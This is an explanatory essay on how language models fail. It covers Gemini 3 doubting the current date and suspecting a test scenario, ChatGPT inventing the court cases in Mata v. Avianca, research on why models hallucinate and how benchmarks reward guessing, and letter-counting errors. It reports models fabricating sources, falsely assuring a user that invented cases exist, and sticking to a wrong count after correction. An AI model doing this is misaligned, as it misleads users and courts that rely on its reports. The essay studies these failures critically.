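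Gemini 3 did this even when it had search results. In February 2026, a user published extracts from its reasoning on several questions about current events. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly answered Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it had noted that the news results suggested "alternate reality or satire". On another question, it described search results about existing AI models such as GPT-5.2 as speculation about the future. On a third, the prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026, and the model took this as further evidence that someone was testing it with an invented scenario.

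The user reported that Gemini 3 nearly always reached a reasonable answer, so the error mainly wasted computation. One person chose these extracts, but they suggest why showing such a model more news may not help. Realistic articles from 2026 are as likely to appear in a well-made test as they are if it really is 2026, so seeing them doesn't change the odds, and the model stays at its starting assumption.

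The suspicion has some basis, because developers do test models on invented scenarios. Another user suggested that Gemini was suspicious because Google had trained it to resist deceptive prompts, but offered no direct evidence.

### Whether current models still do it

The simplest remedy is to tell the model the date. In October 2025, a developer complained in the forum thread *Gemini api 2.5 flash does old web search* that Gemini 2.5 Flash said the 2025 Super Bowl, played that February, had not happened yet. Someone replied that most providers include the current date and time in the model's instructions, and that developers can add them themselves.

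Google's guide to writing prompts, *プロンプト設計戦略*, similarly recommends that developers using Gemini 3 Flash add the words "Remember it is 2026 this year", state the model's January 2025 knowledge cutoff, and turn on search for recent facts. The reminder will be wrong from 1 January 2027 unless developers update it.

A model with access to search can still get the year wrong. Search Engine World's *According to Google AI* (2025) reported that in May 2025 the AI answers in Google's search engine denied that it was 2025. Google had fixed the error by 30 May.

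There appears to be no public measurement of how often the models of late 2026 deny the date. The closest evidence is from a study of whether models can tell real news from invented news. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested four models on articles from after their cutoffs. Each set of five passages contained one fabrication, and the models were given the date and judged each passage separately. They flagged 98% of the fabrications, but also 46% of the genuine passages, ranging from 20% for GLM-5.3 Flash to 68% for Claude Sonnet 5. Because there were four times as many genuine passages, about two thirds of the passages they flagged were real news.

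When Zhang and Stadie told the models that exactly one of the five passages was fabricated, the models picked the right one 94% of the time. They could compare passages well, but they were much too ready to call an unfamiliar event false when they saw it alone. This looks like Gemini 3's problem with the date, where the starting assumption caused more of the error than the weighing of evidence did. But asking whether a passage is fabricated invites suspicion. When three of the models used the same kind of material to make forecasts, they questioned the invented event in only about 4% to 6% of their explanations.

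Current models therefore still have the weakness that causes the date errors, although a date in the prompt usually prevents them. Outdated knowledge can also do harm in ways that far fewer users would notice than a wrong year. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model relied on older, less protective US standards and did not mention that the European Union had set its limit at that level in February 2024.

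### Which explanation fits

Missing information explains much of the Gemini 3 case. The model had been trained on little or no text from 2025 and had no search tool, and it accepted the date as soon as it could look it up. The model itself had not changed, so it must already have been able to accept that it was 2025. But it had reason to doubt its assumption even before it could search, because Karpathy had given it the date and several true headlines.

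Gemini 3 may have learned that people use chatbots long after their training cutoffs but failed to apply this to itself. A tester could check by switching off search, withholding the date, and asking it how long after its cutoff a typical user talks to a model like it, and then what year it is. If it answered "a year or more" but still gave the current year as 2024, that would suggest an unused ability.

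Bing's error is a clearer case of unused ability. The chatbot had produced the correct date and could compare two years, but it used neither when it wrote about the film. Nobody outside Microsoft can now rerun that version to check whether it made this mistake regularly or only in one conversation.

The explanation that the model was doing a different task from the one the user set fits the extracts from February 2026 better than it fits either famous episode. The user had asked about the real world, but Gemini 3's reasoning was partly about how to respond to a fictional one. Its answers were mostly right anyway, because an answer written for a supposedly fictional 2026 is usually also correct for the real one.

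## Inventing court cases

Gemini 3 invented signs of forgery to defend a wrong date. Language models have also invented whole documents, including scientific papers and court decisions. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. The best-known example comes from *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit in New York in 2023.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year limit set by a treaty, the Montreal Convention. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to reply that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". The judge, P. Kevin Castel,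 described what happened next in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023).

Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue the point and got general remarks about the law with no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, for specific holdings, and for "more cases". Castel wrote that the chatbot "complied by making them up". On 1 March 2023, Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the resulting document, which cited six decisions that do not exist.

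One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, looked like a real decision, with a docket number, a citation to a volume and page of the Federal Reporter, and a panel of three real judges. But the docket number and the citation belong to other cases, and one of the judges sits on a different court. The case begins as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes a complaint by Anish Varghese, who could not board an overbooked flight from Bangkok. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish", and the text breaks off without a conclusion.

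The invented decision cited other decisions. Some of those do not exist, some have a real name but the wrong citation, and others are real cases, correctly cited, that do not discuss the point at issue. Another of the six, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, confused the District of Columbia with the state of Washington and cited itself as precedent.

Avianca's lawyers told the court on 15 March that they could not find most of the cases. Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies, and on 25 April they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. It said the same about the others. Schwartz first implied that these replies had reassured him before he filed. He later said that he had asked only in May, after Castel threatened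 sanctions, and that he already doubted the answer.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He did not object to lawyers using reliable AI tools, but he found that these two had acted in bad faith, partly because they stood by the cases after several warnings. Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* himself and failed to find it.

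### How many cases courts have found

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such incidents. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it listed 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The number of cases per quarter fell from 462 to 435 and then 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the decline, and thinks the total is small, all things considered.

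The database counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, usually fake citations. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). It leaves out allegations that a court did not accept, and it cannot include inventions that nobody noticed. It covers the United States best because court records are easier to obtain there. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

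Nobody knows how many court documents people have written with AI, so the total doesn't give an error rate. The decline is more informative, because use of AI in law has probably grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If more people use AI and courts find fewer fabrications, the tools may be fabricating less, users may be checking more, or the remaining errors may be harder to spot. The counts for recent quarters could also rise as Charlotin finds more decisions.

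### Tests of models on legal questions

*Large Legal Fictions* (2024), by Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, measured the problem more directly by asking several models checkable questions about randomly chosen US federal cases. GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time, and Llama 2 did so 88% of the time. These models are now long out of date, but they did better on prominent cases than on obscure ones, which is a useful clue to the cause.

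Legal publishers responded with tools that retrieve real documents before answering. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters with about 200 legal queries and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of the answers. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Retrieval helps a model avoid inventing cases, but the model can still misreport what a real case decided. That error is harder to catch, because a reader who looks up the citation will find a real case.

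### Why pretraining produces false statements

Models often invent a case when they could say they know of none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that pretraining leads a model to produce false statements even if all its training text is true, and that the usual tests then reward it for guessing. Three of the four researchers were at OpenAI.

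The first part of the argument shows that writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are true statements drawn from the training text and half are plausible false ones picked at random. The task is to label each item valid or false. Any language model can be used to take this quiz, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Anything above a certain threshold counts as "valid" and everything else as "false". The threshold is 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

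err ≥ 2 × err_quiz − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes a false statement, err_quiz is the share of the quiz it gets wrong, and |*V*| is the number of possible valid statements. The last term, δ, is the size of the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the source of the training text.

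A model can fail the quiz in two ways. A false statement may score above the threshold, which means the model also writes it with at least the threshold probability. Or a true statement may score below the threshold. Suppose true statements making up 30% of the training text score too low. If δ is zero, the model gives 30% of its probability to everything below the threshold. The true statements there are few and each has a tiny probability, so most of the 30% goes to false ones. The factor of two appears because true and false statements each make up only half of the quiz.

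If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, one date is right, 364 are wrong, and a model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date "false". This is wrong for the true half of the quiz, so err_quiz is 1/2. With δ at zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model actually names a wrong date 364 times in 365, also about 99.7%.

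A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because when δ is large, rescaling the model's probabilities would reduce its training penalty. The result therefore applies to models fresh from pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues do not think hallucination is inevitable in a finished product. They point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a database of answers and a calculator, and responded "I don't know" to everything else.

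### Facts that appear only once

The size of the problem depends on how many facts are like that birthday. Kalai and colleagues estimate this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting will be a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear often, so models rarely get them wrong.

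Court citations fit this pattern well. Their layout follows strict rules and recurs throughout legal writing, so a model can learn it. But no rule determines which case starts on a given page of a given volume, and an obscure decision may appear in the training text once or not at all. The citation for *Varghese* was laid out correctly, but its numbers were wrong. The theory also predicts that models do better on prominent cases, as Dahl and colleagues found.

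The estimate assumes that the answers are arbitrary, that the training text has no mistakes, and that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the last two assumptions fail. The first assumption fits a case's page number much better than the court's reasoning, which often follows from earlier law.

### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, which means declining to answer or saying it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so even a poor guess scores better on average than abstaining. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one could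 give partial credit.

The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the set of factual questions that Oumi later used to test AI Overviews. o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made many fewer errors because it often abstained. Yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred it.

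The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than a fraction *t* sure, the penalty for a wrong answer is *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a target of 75%, that is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure of an answer can then expect

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6

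Abstaining scores 0, so it is the better choice. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the model should answer.

Kalai and colleagues tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When the question offered credit for abstaining equivalent to a one-point penalty, all four scored higher on that scale than when the question did not mention scoring. Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5 from 0.05 to 0.18. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at 3 and 9 points all four still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

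This shows that models can adjust their guessing to a stated penalty, at least a little. The experiment didn't involve training any models, so it doesn't show that changing the tests would lead developers to build models that invent less. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, and Schwartz didn't state one.

### The objection that incentives are not the root cause

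In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that hallucination comes from the transformer, the design behind current language models, and that no change in scoring can remove it. A transformer has to produce a next token, so in their view it never chooses between guessing and staying silent. Its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, not whether a statement is true. Where the training text has little on a subject, the model produces something plausible. On their account, "I don't know" is also a pattern that the model has learned to produce in certain contexts.

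Their evidence comes from a system called a Licensing Oracle, which checks a model's claims against a structured store of facts and makes the model abstain when a claim fails. They report that the system prevented all false answers in their tests, and conclude that only an outside check of this kind can eliminate hallucination.

The two sides agree on more than the title suggests. Kalai and colleagues also trace the first false statements to pretraining, before any test rewards a guess. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that better incentives may reduce guessing. A transformer must produce some token, but that token can be the start of "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

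The main disagreement is about whether anything inside the model can indicate when it should abstain. Ackermann and Emanuilov say that a transformer cannot represent what it does and does not know. The oracle experiment cannot settle this, because an outside check could work even if an inside one were possible. An outside check also helps only with facts in its store. A better test is to look inside a model for a signal that separates questions it can answer from questions it cannot.

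### A default reply of "can't answer"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found such a signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They broke the model's internal state down into features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and then traced how the features affected each other and the output.

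One group of features promotes replying that the model can't answer, and it is active by default when a user asks a question. If the question is about someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress this default and the model answers. If the name is unfamiliar, such as Michael Batkin, the default stays on and the model declines. To test this, the researchers asked about Batkin and artificially switched on the "known answer" features, and the model invented an answer, that he plays chess.

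The mechanism can misfire when the model recognises a name but doesn't have the requested fact. When the researchers asked the model to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the model's default of declining to answer, so it gave a plausible title even though it could not produce a correct one.

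Something similar could have happened to Schwartz. Airlines, federal courts and the Montreal Convention are familiar subjects, so a question about them might suppress a "can't answer" reply even if the model has no relevant case. This is speculation. Nobody outside OpenAI can examine the 2023 version of ChatGPT, which may not have had the same mechanism, and Anthropic's researchers studied only a few short questions in one model.

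The finding counts against the strongest form of the objection, because this transformer does have an internal switch between answering and declining. But it supports a weaker form, since the switch seems to respond to familiarity, which is only a rough guide to whether the model has the answer.

### Signs that an answer is invented

Researchers can also detect invented references using only the model's answers. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2024), Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues asked models for references on a topic and then asked separately, several times, who had written each one. The answers tended to agree for real references and to differ for invented ones, because an invented title has no fixed set of authors for the model to recall.

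Schwartz's question to ChatGPT was a weaker test. He asked directly whether the case was real, and his wording suggests that he asked in the same conversation where the chatbot had supplied it. If so, ChatGPT was continuing from text that included its own earlier answers, just as Bing was continuing from its earlier claims about the *Avatar* film. Asking in several new conversations who had decided *Varghese*, and what the facts were, would probably have produced conflicting answers.

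Kalai and colleagues used a similar check in their 2026 experiment. Each model answered a question twice, independently, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were not, the system abstained. The table shows the approximate results on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
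|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For the first three models, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers. Much of the information needed to avoid those errors was therefore available from the model, without a database or a search engine. The check also removed some of every model's right answers, so a test that counts only right answers would discourage a developer from using it. It missed errors that a model made consistently, which were most common for Claude Opus 4.5.

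Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' internal activations helped predict whether an answer was accurate. This differs from the evidence from letter counting that a model can encode a correct answer without outputting it. An invented case has no correct version to encode, so the model could at most encode a sign that the case is doubtful.

### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers a model gave divided by the number of questions it did not answer correctly. The firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) lists rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

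The 59% rate measures how often the model guesses when it lacks the right answer, not what share of all its answers are false. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the other 20 gives about 12 wrong answers. A model that answers only 40 correctly and guesses on 20% of the other 60 also gives 12. The rate therefore has to be read together with accuracy.

Applying the same calculation to the table above shows that, without the consistency check, Gemini 3 Pro guessed on well over 90% of the questions it did not get right, and Claude Opus 4.5 on about half. These questions differ from those in AA-Omniscience, so the figures can't be compared directly with Gemini 4's. But the gap between over 90% and 11% or less is large enough to suggest that Google's newer models abstain much more readily.

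Current leading models invent answers at rates from 4% to 59% on the same test, which is also evidence in the dispute about incentives. If the transformer design alone determined the rate, it should not vary this much, so training or instructions must account for much of the difference. A low rate doesn't prove that a model abstains on the right questions, since it could also result from declining many questions that the model would have answered correctly.

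None of these tests includes requests for court cases. The questions people ask when preparing a legal argument also differ from quiz questions, because they are usually worded as if a supporting case exists.

### Weighing the explanations

In *Mata*, ChatGPT had no real case that supported the argument, and there may not have been one to find. Avianca's lawyers told the court that Mata's side had not cited any existing authority for it. Removing a bad document might have fixed the answer in the rock case, but here even a perfect search might have found nothing, and the right reply would have been that no supporting case had turned up. The lack of information therefore explains why ChatGPT could not cite a real case, but not why it invented false ones.

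ChatGPT may have lacked the ability to tell a real case from one it had made up. This is hard to rule out for the 2023 model because nobody tested it repeatedly on Schwartz's questions at the time. The evidence suggests that later models have some ability to tell when they are inventing an answer, but that much of it has no effect on their replies to ordinary prompts. They often contradict themselves when they invent, can notice the contradiction when asked to compare two answers, and abstain more when the question includes a penalty for wrong answers. Their remaining errors and scores below zero show that the ability itself is also poor.

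ChatGPT may also have treated Schwartz's first request, which was to argue a position, as a request for text in the style of a legal brief. A model doing that will include citations, because briefs have them. This could explain the first invented cases, but not the reply that *Varghese* "does indeed exist", because a question about whether a case is real has only one reasonable meaning.

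## Miscounting the letters in a word

For a long time, even the largest language models answered "two" when asked "How many r's are in strawberry?" The correct answer is three. Rabe, Clymo and Dong note in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) that the mistake became a popular example of how language models fail. When ChatGPT invented court cases for Steven Schwartz, its prompt contained no real ones. A spelling question looks easier because the user has already typed the word.

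### Why the letters are hard to see

The usual explanation is tokenization. GPT-4 receives "strawberry" as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", not as ten letters. To answer correctly, the model must have learned that "str" contains one r, "aw" none and "berry" two, and must then add up the counts. The split also changes if a space, a capital letter or a bracket comes first. Rabe and colleagues list 16 ways of writing the word that together use 22 different tokens, and a model has to learn the spelling of each token from its training text.

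Models do learn a good deal about spelling this way. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, trained probes on 16 open models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They placed each word in a sentence unrelated to its spelling, such as one stating that the word "cat" appears in it. From the word's own tokens, the probes identified its first, last and most frequent letter more accurately than simple facts such as its length would allow. About 70% of this signal was already in the token embeddings, before any layer had processed them. A model therefore has some information about a word's letters from the start, but it has no sequence of letters to count.

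### Testing the usual explanation

In early 2025, Conde, Martínez and colleagues tested GPT-4o for their paper *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* by asking it to count the r's in 7,790 English words. It got 1,188 wrong, or 15.3%. They then trained it further on the number of r's in a separate set of words, and its errors on the original words fell to 57, or 0.7%. The training did not change how the model split words into tokens, so tokenization had not made the task impossible.

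The same training cut GPT-4o's error rate for the letter m from 11.77% to 1.60%, but for the letter a the rate only fell from 12.98% to 12.62%. The improvement on m suggests that the model did more than memorise how many r's each token contains, while the small change on a suggests that it did not learn a fully general way to count letters.

In *CHARBENCH*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) ran a larger test of whether accuracy depends on how the tokenizer splits a word. They gave seven models strings of 4 to 10 characters and told them to reply with only a number. The models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time on average, and GPT-4o scored highest at 89%. Whether a model was correct had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in the word (−0.05 on average). The correlation was stronger for the word's length (−0.21) and the true count (−0.31). Squaring these correlations shows that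 the true count accounts for about 9% of the variation in correctness, and the number of tokens for about 0.2%.

This is weaker evidence against the usual explanation than it seems. The models received every word in the test as tokens, so the result can't show how they would do with separate letters. The number of tokens is also an ambiguous measure, because if two words are equally long, the one with more tokens has fewer letters per token. Tokenization mattered more when Uzan and Pinter asked where in a word a letter first or last occurs. The models averaged only 44% for the first occurrence and 32% for the last, and GPT-4o did worse the longer the token that contained the letter.

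*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether open models could count the total number of letters in a word. With reasoning switched off, accuracy fell from 97.7% on words of one token to 46.2% on words of six or more. Words with six tokens are usually long, so length could explain much of this drop. Comparing English words with random strings of the same lengths controls for this. Tokenizers cut the random strings into shorter pieces, averaging 1.9 letters per token instead of 3.2. Across the benchmark's six tasks, the random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 comparisons that showed a significant difference. Models usually do better on familiar text, so this suggests that packing letters into tokens makes these tasks harder.

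The most direct test keeps the task the same and changes only the tokens. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs*, had GPT-4o-mini count the a's in random strings of a's and b's. They wrote the strings either normally, so that the tokenizer merged neighbouring letters, or with separators that gave each letter its own token.

| Length and method | Merged letters | Separate letters |
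|---|---|---|
| 10–20 letters, immediate answer | 30.1% | 50.7% |
| 10–20 letters, step by step | 45.7% | 96.8% |
| 30–40 letters, immediate answer | 6.4% | 7.9% |
| 30–40 letters, step by step | 2.0% | 56.1% |

Separating the letters helped far more when the model could also write out its reasoning step by step. On the longer strings, reasoning step by step from merged letters was slightly less accurate than answering immediately.

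Rabe and colleagues trained two small models on the same data in the same order, but in one of them they added information about each token's spelling to its embedding. This model answered "3" to the strawberry question, and the ordinary one answered "2". On a larger set of words, the spelling information raised accuracy at counting letters from 12.6% to 27.4%. The model still got nearly three quarters of the questions wrong, so access to the letters is not enough for reliable counting at this size.

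### Why writing the letters out helps

If a model first writes "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y", each letter usually gets its own token. If it also writes a running count, it only has to decide at each step whether the next letter is an r and, if so, add one. It can then copy the last number as its answer.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model must work this way, because counting takes more steps as a string gets longer and a transformer has a fixed number of layers. They place transformers that answer immediately in TC⁰, a class of circuits with a fixed number of layers, and state that such circuits cannot do even simple arithmetic. This is wrong, because TC⁰ circuits include threshold gates, which test whether at least a certain number of inputs are on, so they can count. We could also infer little about a ten-letter word from a limit on strings of unlimited length. The experiments support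 the more modest claim that the models tested count much more reliably when they can spread the work over many tokens.

Writing out the steps can also introduce errors. When *Attention Deficits in Language Models* tested the strawberry question, a model with a long written trace answered 6, the number of r's in the whole trace. With an even longer trace, it answered 8, the number of r's in a recent part of that trace. The model had to work out the right count and also keep track of which word the count was for.

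### Whether small models hold the right count

If models learn spelling, they might compute the right count internally and then fail to write it. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) claim in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that this happens. They tested twelve open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Half had been post-trained.

The test had 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with the correct answers divided equally among 1, 2 and 3. Each model had to give the number as its next token. Guessing would score 33%. Models without post-training scored close to that, and those with post-training scored around 40%. The models' answers hardly depended on the word. Without post-training, the Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, and the Llama models gave each answer about equally often.

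Datta and colleagues then trained probes to recover the count from the models' internal states, and tested them on words the probes had not seen. At the last token of the word, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in most layers, even when the model later answered wrongly. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

To find where the model lost the count, the researchers applied the logit lens to about 100 questions it had answered wrongly. At each layer, they subtracted the probability of the correct answer from that of the model's eventual answer. This gap grew in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer's attention added about 9 percentage points to the gap, and its MLP, which transforms each token's state separately, added another 8. Datta and colleagues conclude that these late components suppress the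 correct answer.

But the gap can grow without any suppression. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "1" has a probability of 30% before the last layer and the correct answer, "3", has 20%. If the last layer raises "1" to 60% and leaves "3" at 20%, the gap grows from 10 points to 40, even though "3" was never ahead. Looking only at the model's errors makes this problem worse. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answers 1, so any layer that favours "1" will seem to suppress the correct answer in a sample of its errors. On questions where 1 is correct, the same layer would seem to help.

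The researchers also used activation patching, swapping internal states between prompts with different words or letters. No single attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention) carried the count to the answer. One head in Qwen's last layer made the correct answer less likely, but this experiment used only prompts on which the model already favoured the correct answer, so it doesn't show what happens when the model is wrong. Datta and colleagues do not report the direct test of suppression, which would be to switch off the late components and see whether the model starts to count correctly.

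The probes may also have relied on shortcuts instead of the count, which testing them on new words does not rule out, although it does rule out memorisation. Longer words tend to contain more of any given letter, for example, so a probe that detects length can beat chance. When Acharya and colleagues checked for this in their own models, probes for letter counts did no better than predictors that used only facts such as the word's length and which letters it contains. The researchers could measure a separate count signal only after choosing words for which these shortcuts were useless. Shortcuts probably can't explain all of the 80% that Datta and colleagues found, but nobody has measured how much they explain.

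Larger models may also behave differently, although Datta and colleagues saw no improvement between their smaller and larger models. Acharya and colleagues tested models up to 14 billion parameters with prompts that asked about a word's last letter. They found that larger models had more information about the letter at the point where they answer. A probe for the letter was less accurate at that point than at the word itself in the smallest model, but more accurate in Phi-4, one of the largest. A probe's accuracy does not show that the model uses the information.

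### Counting ten apples

A similar experiment avoided the problem of hidden letters by having models count whole words. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) wrote "apple" ten times with spaces in between and asked five small models how many times it appeared. Each "apple" was a single token. Two Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, answered 10. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14.

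The logit lens shows how Llama-3.2-1B produces 8. The model has 16 layers, and up to layer 12 its most likely next token is not a number. After layer 13, the leading number is 12. The attention in layer 14 leaves it at 12, but that layer's MLP changes it to 8, where it stays through the last layer. The correct answer, 10, is among the five most likely tokens from layer 14 on, but it ranks below 8.

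A probe could predict the number of repetitions almost perfectly from every layer after the embedding. Venkatesh concludes that the model represents the count correctly and that the MLP in layer 14 overwrites it.

The details do not fit this account well, because the MLP replaced 12, not 10. It also turned 12 into 8 when the list had 8, 9, 12 or 15 words, so the leading number before layer 14 did not follow the length of the list. The probe may have succeeded for a simpler reason. In all 13 of Venkatesh's prompts, which had 3 to 15 repetitions, the count equaled the length of the list, and a longer list put the end of the prompt at a later position. The probe could therefore have predicted the count from the length or the position, even if the model had never counted anything.

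If a list mixed in other words, the count of the repeated word would differ from the length of the list. Venkatesh did not use such lists for the probe, but did give the models a list of nine apples and a banana. All five models got it wrong when the words were separated by spaces. Qwen2.5-3B, which had been right about the ten apples, answered 10 again, so it may have been reporting the length of the list both times.

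Venkatesh tested the overwriting claim more directly with two interventions. One was to switch off the MLP in layer 14 of Llama-3.2-1B. The other was to replace the output of the comparable MLP in Llama-3.2-3B, in layer 26, with that MLP's average output for lists of different words.

| Apples in the list | 1B model, unchanged | 1B model, layer 14 MLP off | 3B model, layer 26 MLP averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
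| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 |

In the smaller model, switching off the MLP never produced a correct answer. The answer for ten apples stayed the same, and the answer for eight changed from correct to wrong. This MLP affects some answers, but the experiment gives no evidence that it was suppressing a correct count.

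The larger model gives better evidence for the claim. When the MLP's output was averaged, the model's answers rose with the length of the list and were right for 8, 9 and 11 apples. The model therefore had some usable information about the length, and the MLP had been interfering with it. But the information was imprecise, because the model still got 10 apples wrong.

Changing the separators also helped the 3B model, which answered 10 when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the apples. With commas, the MLP in layer 26 also pushed the answer away from 14 instead of towards it. The 1B model answered 8 with or without commas. The paper reports in its main results that commas fixed Qwen2.5-1.5B's answer, but in its appendix that no separator did.

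The success with commas is also limited. Every list in this comparison had ten items, and when the ten words were all different, the 3B model answered 11 with or without commas. Venkatesh ran each prompt ten times with random sampling switched off, so the outputs were identical and the repeats add no evidence about other lists.

### Current models and the strawberry question

By November 2025, the most advanced models answered the original strawberry question correctly. On 16 November, Rabe and colleagues tried variants on ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini, and found errors in all three after a few attempts. Gemini failed when they misspelled "strawberry" with an extra r and added a bracket. Other failures involved made-up words. The researchers chose these examples because the models got them wrong, so the examples don't show how often the models miscounted.

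Rabe and colleagues also published screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question. A model that had memorised the answer would probably get the original question right and close variants wrong. But developers may not have done this on purpose, because by 2025 the web was full of discussions of the question and a model could have learned the answer in ordinary pretraining. Either way, answering "three" for "strawberry" is no longer good evidence that a model can count letters. A better test would use many other words of the same length, less famous than "strawberry", that also contain three of the same letter.

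Newer open models do well on some tasks of this kind. When Larni and colleagues showed the Qwen3.5 models four worked examples and asked for the length of a string, the smallest model scored 70% and the largest, with 27 billion parameters, scored 96%. But the best model they tested was right only 6.75% of the time when asked to find the text between two character positions in a long document. Letting a model reason did not always help. Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at recognising palindromes fell from 95% to 89% with reasoning on.

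Voice assistants still miscount letters. In July 2026, a day after OpenAI released the voice model GPT-Live-1, *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* (Dellinger, 2026) reported that the model had told a TikTok user known as Husk that "seventeen" has two e's, when it has four. Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode again in September, and it said three. It gave the same answer after spelling the word out letter by letter, according to *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026), and repeated it when Husk objected.

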